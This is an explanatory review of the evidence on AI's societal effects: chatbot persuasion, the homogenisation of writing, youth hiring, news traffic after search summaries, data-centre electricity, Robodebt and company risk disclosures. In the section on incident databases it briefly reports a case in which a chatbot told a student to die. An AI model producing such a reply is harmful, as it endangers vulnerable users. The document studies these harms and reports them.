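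Reach is much harder to estimate. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to attract people who would often rather do something else. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods were much easier to expand. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that public opinion will remain difficult to change lastingly.

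This argument applies less well to the companies that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. If such a company reached half of all voters, the same calculation would give a shift of 1 point. These conversations might be less persuasive than those in the experiments, but the company would not have to pay for voters' attention.

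The calculation also assumes that only one side uses a chatbot. If a rival campaign reached 8% of voters with an equally persuasive one, the net shift would fall from 0.2 points to 0.04. But rivals cannot cancel out a bias in a system they both depend on. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, which would be a form of power concentration. Even when campaigns cancel out each other's effect on votes, voters could end up believing more false claims.

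In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom a description of a planned campaign contact. When the description mentioned an AI chatbot instead of a human campaigner, people judged the organisation behind it about half a point more harshly on a seven-point scale. They also found the contact less acceptable, though they were no less willing to take part. These are reactions to a description, and people who used the chatbot might feel differently. If the reaction is real, a campaign that uses a chatbot could persuade some of the people it contacts but lose the trust of others who only hear about it.

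Finally, a shift in average opinion is a poor measure of mobilisation. A chatbot that got existing supporters to vote or donate could affect an election without changing anyone's mind. The petition experiments suggest this is possible, although signing a petition takes little effort.

### Measuring homogenization

Homogenization is a rise in the average similarity between pairs of works. To measure it, researchers usually turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then calculate a similarity score s for every pair and take the average. For n texts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the average is:

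S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × (sum of s over all pairs)

Suppose three stories have pairwise similarity scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an average of 0.3. If the writers use AI and the scores become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average rises to 0.5. These scores don't measure quality, so all three stories could be better than before.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and randomly assigned some of them access to plot ideas from a language model. Other people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Stories written with AI ideas scored higher on average, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but they were also more similar to each other. As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of shared knowledge, each person had good reason to use the AI,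 but the loss fell on the group.

The convergence can also favor one culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about topics from their own culture, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, mostly because the Indian participants' writing moved toward American styles. Shelby and colleagues describe this kind of change in their concern about the export of Western ideas. Detecting it requires comparing the groups separately, because an average over all pairs of texts would not reveal it.

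Using a wider range of AI systems may not make writing more varied, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and found that they repeated themselves and each other on open-ended questions. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were variations on two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. These findings are about what models write, and people who edit or reject the suggestions may produce more varied work.

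Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that researchers measuring diversity need to state which differences matter, because texts with a wide vocabulary can still tell the same story. In one test, he asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the opening words referred to the nurse as "his", the model sometimes went on to write the nurse as a woman. A general similarity score could easily miss this pattern.

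Rios-Sialer also reviews attempts to restore variety, many of which work poorly. Raising a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, adds more incoherence than novelty. The training that makes models safer and more helpful tends to reduce variety further, and changing settings afterwards does not undo this.

*Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) adapted Doshi and Hauser's experiment by taking the plot ideas from ten AI "personas" with different backgrounds and ways of thinking. The resulting stories were as varied as stories written without AI. The loss of variety in the original experiment therefore depended on giving everyone ideas from the same narrow range, and AI help need not cause it. A company could vary its suggestions in this way, but individual users would have little reason to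 ask for it, since each sees only their own story.

### From participants to whole societies

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment similar on average, except for what the researchers change. If the groups' opinions or stories then differ by more than chance would explain, the AI system caused the difference. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that chatbots can change opinions and that shared AI suggestions can make writing more alike, at least for the people, models and tasks studied.

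A society differs from a large group of experimental participants because its members influence each other. Someone persuaded by a chatbot may convince a friend, or the friend may talk them out of it. Journalists may expose a false claim, and the other party may answer it. Most experiments deliberately exclude such influences because they would make it harder to compare the group that used the AI with the group that did not. Trust in elections emerges from these interactions, so adding up individual changes of opinion cannot measure it. A more realistic test would assign AI systems to some whole towns or online communities and not to others, then follow all the communities for years. This would be difficult with chatbots that almost anyone can already use.

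The writing experiments raise a similar problem, because every story counted equally and nobody chose what to publish. In a real market, stories might become more varied again if readers tired of similar ones and rewarded unusual ones, or more alike if publishers picked whatever resembled last year's success. Researchers would need to track the variety of published work over time and separate the effect of AI from fashions that make writers imitate each other anyway.

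Persuasion is an ordinary part of democracy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and a voter who changes her mind because of accurate information may be better off. To show harm to a democracy, researchers would need evidence of something other than persuasion itself, such as voters acting on false claims, citizens losing trust in fair elections, or a few companies gaining control over which arguments people hear.

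## Records of deployed systems: jobs, news, energy, public administration and incidents

Payrolls, browsing histories, electricity estimates and government files show what happened in real economies and institutions, which experiments on chatbots cannot. But nobody assigned the technology at random, so researchers can mistake the effects of other changes in the same years for those of the technology.

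### Jobs for young workers

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations had about 89 young workers in 2026 for every 100 in 2022, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others.

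Total employment among young workers fell by only about 2%, so the gap doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%, and among workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring, since they left or lost exposed jobs less often than before. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

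*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) counted hires in France instead of workers, using administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026. The records covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap in hiring between exposed and less exposed occupations was 20.8 points for people aged 21 to 29 and 3.8 points for an older group. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year.

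| What researchers counted | Ages | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, to June 2026 | 22–25 | −11% | +10% |
| French permanent hires, to March 2026 | 21–29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| French permanent contracts ending, to March 2026 | 21–29 | −23% | −6% |

The French percentages correspond to a smaller change in the number of people at work, although they look larger. Suppose an occupation has 100 young workers, and 20 join and 20 leave each year. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, then 14.4 join and 15.4 leave, so the occupation loses one worker a year. Fewer departures may also explain part of the fall in hiring, because firms then have fewer vacancies to fill. Consistent with this, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. However, firms that adopt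 AI early may have been growing faster for other reasons, which weakens the comparison.

Canadian evidence is weaker still. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the cause was a weak labor market rather than AI, though AI may have had a smaller additional effect. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but some indications that certain people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Sweden, where a weaker economy explains most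 of the fall in job advertisements but young people have more trouble entering fields related to AI.

### What else could explain the gap

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think AI did not cause the US pattern. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI only narrowed from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work.

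The pandemic is another possible explanation. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, but the remaining 17 left young workers in exposed occupations well below where they had been before it.

Education makes the largest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap halved, from 18 points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

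The gap also depends on the sample, since ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Over 2022–2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a national census survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

The similar age pattern in two countries with different labor laws makes a purely American explanation less likely. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) also found that early-career employment fell after 2022 in both the United States and the European Union, with larger relative declines in more exposed groups. AI plausibly caused part of the change, but none of these studies establishes how much. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains that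 the total effect remains unknown because too little time has passed and firms still use AI modestly. Genre and Parpais report from a survey of some 7,000 French firms that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but mainly in support functions.

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, it could harm more than the people who miss out, because most professions train their senior staff in junior jobs. A firm that stops hiring beginners can still recruit experienced workers trained elsewhere, but when most firms do this, the supply of experienced workers shrinks. Employment figures for 2026 would not yet show that loss.

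### Search summaries and news traffic

News publishers lose income if people find what they need on a search page instead of visiting the publishers' sites. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, studied 900 US adults who shared their browsing records for March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

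Google decides which searches get a summary, so these figures do not show that summaries halved clicks. Full questions got summaries much more often than searches of one or two words, and many questions have short answers that need no further reading.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people click after 5% of searches for a quick fact and 17% of all other searches, whether or not they see a summary. If quick facts make up three-quarters of the searches with summaries and one-sixth of those without, the click rates are:

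with a summary: 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 17% = 8%

without a summary: (1/6) × 5% + (5/6) × 17% = 15%

The example reproduces Pew's result even though its summaries have no effect on clicks. Real summaries probably do reduce clicks, since they are meant to answer the question on the page, but measuring the reduction would require hiding them from randomly chosen users.

Pew's study covers every kind of website, and news sites made up only about 5% of the links in both summaries and ordinary results, so the average may be wrong for newspapers. Some lost clicks also do more harm than others. A reader who wanted a football score loses nothing by skipping the article, but a local paper that loses enough readers may stop sending reporters to council meetings. To show harm to public knowledge, a study would have to track publishers' income and reporting as well as their traffic.

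A case from Turkey is closer to such harm. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent news outlets there lost 60–80% of their traffic in November 2024 after Google changed how its search engine ranks pages. The loss threatened the outlets' income and the freedom of the press. The cause was a change in ranking, so a society's supply of news can depend on one company's software even without AI summaries.

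### Electricity for data centers

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. In its main scenario, their use reaches about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's consumption.

Those totals include video streaming, online banking, stored photographs and everything else that data centers do. The IEA's closest measure of AI's electricity use is the consumption of accelerated servers, which contain specialised chips and mostly run AI. It expects these servers to account for almost half of the growth to 2030. Total consumption grows by 530 terawatt-hours in the scenario, so their share would be a little under 265 terawatt-hours. Ordinary servers account for about a fifth of the growth, and cooling and other equipment for the rest.

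All of these figures are estimates, including the one for 2024. Operators rarely publish how much electricity their AI systems use, so the IEA works from the number of machines sold and assumptions about how hard they run. Company reports don't resolve this uncertainty. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, but this total covers the whole company, not just its AI systems.

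Schön and colleagues also cite a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could take up about 70% of data-center capacity by 2030. This is compatible with the IEA's figures because capacity is the most power a site can draw, while consumption is the energy it uses over time. McKinsey puts capacity in 2023 at about 60 gigawatts. Running all of that capacity at full power for a year would take about 526 terawatt-hours, well above the IEA's estimate of consumption for 2024.

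Data centers use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can use a large share of the supply in one place. The United States accounts for about 45% of data-center electricity consumption, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. In Ireland, data centers used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. People who live near a cluster of data centers share its grid and water supply, while the users may be on another continent. The environmental damage from the electricity depends on how it is generated locally.

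Schön and colleagues conclude that environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on marginalized communities while a few rich organisations get the benefits. Their evidence is a selective literature review and six interviews, which they present as illustrations. It shows how burdens can shift, but not how often they do.

Research on the environmental effects of AI has concentrated on what is easiest to count. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of these effects. Of those studies, 72% dealt with energy use or carbon dioxide and fewer than 5% with water. Only 11% examined systemic effects, such as efficiency gains that make a service cheaper and so increase its use.

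Most of the studies (82%) suggested that AI helps the environment. Many tested applications designed to do so, such as software for managing electricity grids. Among studies of systemic effects, the share was 53%.

### Robodebt and lawful government

The clearest record of damage to a political institution comes from an automated Australian government scheme, later known as Robodebt, which used no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The software compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks. If the figures differed and the person gave no explanation that the agency accepted, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year.

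Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims benefits only while she has no work. Averaging her annual income of 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars a fortnight, although she never earned that amount in any single fortnight.

To see the resulting debt, assume a simplified benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150. With no income, she was entitled to the full 600. With an imagined income of 500, the calculation is:

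600 − 0.5 × (500 − 150) = 425 dollars

The software calculates that she was overpaid 175 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for 2,275 dollars that she does not owe. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and people on welfare often have irregular work.

Officials had used averaging before, but staff had usually checked the results. Automation removed much of that checking and let officials send thousands of notices a week. Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.73 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million.

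The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Individuals lost money, received calls from debt collectors and suffered severe distress. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the inquiry.

The scheme also harmed lawful government. In 2014, before it began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead. When tribunal members later ruled against such debts, the government did not appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts. It did not concede in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019.

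Refunds can repay the people who received false bills, but they don't fix a system in which a government demanded money for years without legal authority and the usual checks failed to stop it. Australians who never claimed a benefit also have an interest in their government acting lawfully and in those checks working, which is the interest Smuha describes.

The evidence that Robodebt caused harm is much stronger than the evidence that algorithms harmed jobs or news. Anyone can recalculate a debt from the formula, and the inquiry could compel officials to testify and hand over documents. The inquiry could not measure how much Robodebt reduced public trust in government, because many other events also affect that trust. Few automated systems get this kind of investigation.

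### Company filings and incident databases

Most of what researchers know about failures of deployed AI comes from incident databases, which are public lists of harmful events compiled mainly from news reports. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three of these databases and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about these kinds of harm. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements.

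The researchers used two language models to sort incidents and passages from company filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples of the models' labels against a human's. They could match 1,901 incidents to a company's filings from before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing.

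Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of 796 system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of 169 social system harms. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent, had disclosed the type of risk involved in its Gemini chatbot telling a student to die, a system failure, but not the type involved in the Turkish media outlets' loss of traffic, a social system harm.

| Social system harm | Incidents | Never disclosed |
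|---|---|---|
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 65 | 65 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 64 | 62 |
| Concentration of power | 40 | 38 |

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this disclosure gap arose only because some companies disclose more risks than others. Among the 13 companies involved in both kinds of harm, the share of incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed beforehand was still 52 percentage points higher for system failures than for social system harms. Disclosure of social system harms also improved little over time. Companies had not disclosed the risk type beforehand in 99% of these incidents before 2024 and 96% afterwards. For discrimination and toxic content affecting groups, the undisclosed share fell from 85% to 3%.

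Their category is narrower than Shelby and colleagues' original, which also includes employment, the environment and damage to the creative economy. Companies did better on two of these. They failed to disclose the risk in 55–64% of employment incidents and in no more than 42% of incidents that devalued economic or cultural work, so a broader category would have given a figure above 2%. The finding is very consistent for the harms it covers, which are those to information, politics and the distribution of power.

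A likely reason is that such harms cost the company little. People can often complain or sue when a company violates their privacy, but few can claim compensation for a decline in public knowledge. Smuha's legal argument centers on this obstacle. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that fines would turn these harms into financial risks, which companies would have to disclose. They could not observe costs directly, so they cannot rule out that some companies had costs they did not mention.

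The databases also have gaps because they depend on media coverage, which favors large companies in English-speaking countries. Matching to SEC filings then removes 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents, because they involve no company registered with the SEC. This excludes OpenAI, although it is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It would also exclude schemes run by government agencies, such as Robodebt.

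A larger problem is that an entry requires a specific event, and someone must notice the harm, connect it to a particular system and report it. A graduate who receives no job offer cannot tell whether AI was the reason, and when a newspaper loses a few readers a day, the harm has no single date. In both cases the harm is the difference between what happened and what would otherwise have happened, which only a comparison across many people can reveal.

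Even when a slow harm enters a database, the incident count is a poor measure of its size. Allmendinger and colleagues treat an ongoing episode, with any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident, so an episode that produced hundreds of thousands of false debts would count the same as one offensive chatbot reply. They also excluded news reports of hazards that had not yet caused harm, so a gradual loss of the public's ability to recognise forged recordings would not appear until someone could identify a resulting harm.

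Regularly published statistics can reveal some of what these lists miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish updated employment indicators, which would show a widening gap even if journalists reported no cases. However, such figures do not identify the company or system responsible, which a regulator would need to know before imposing a fine.
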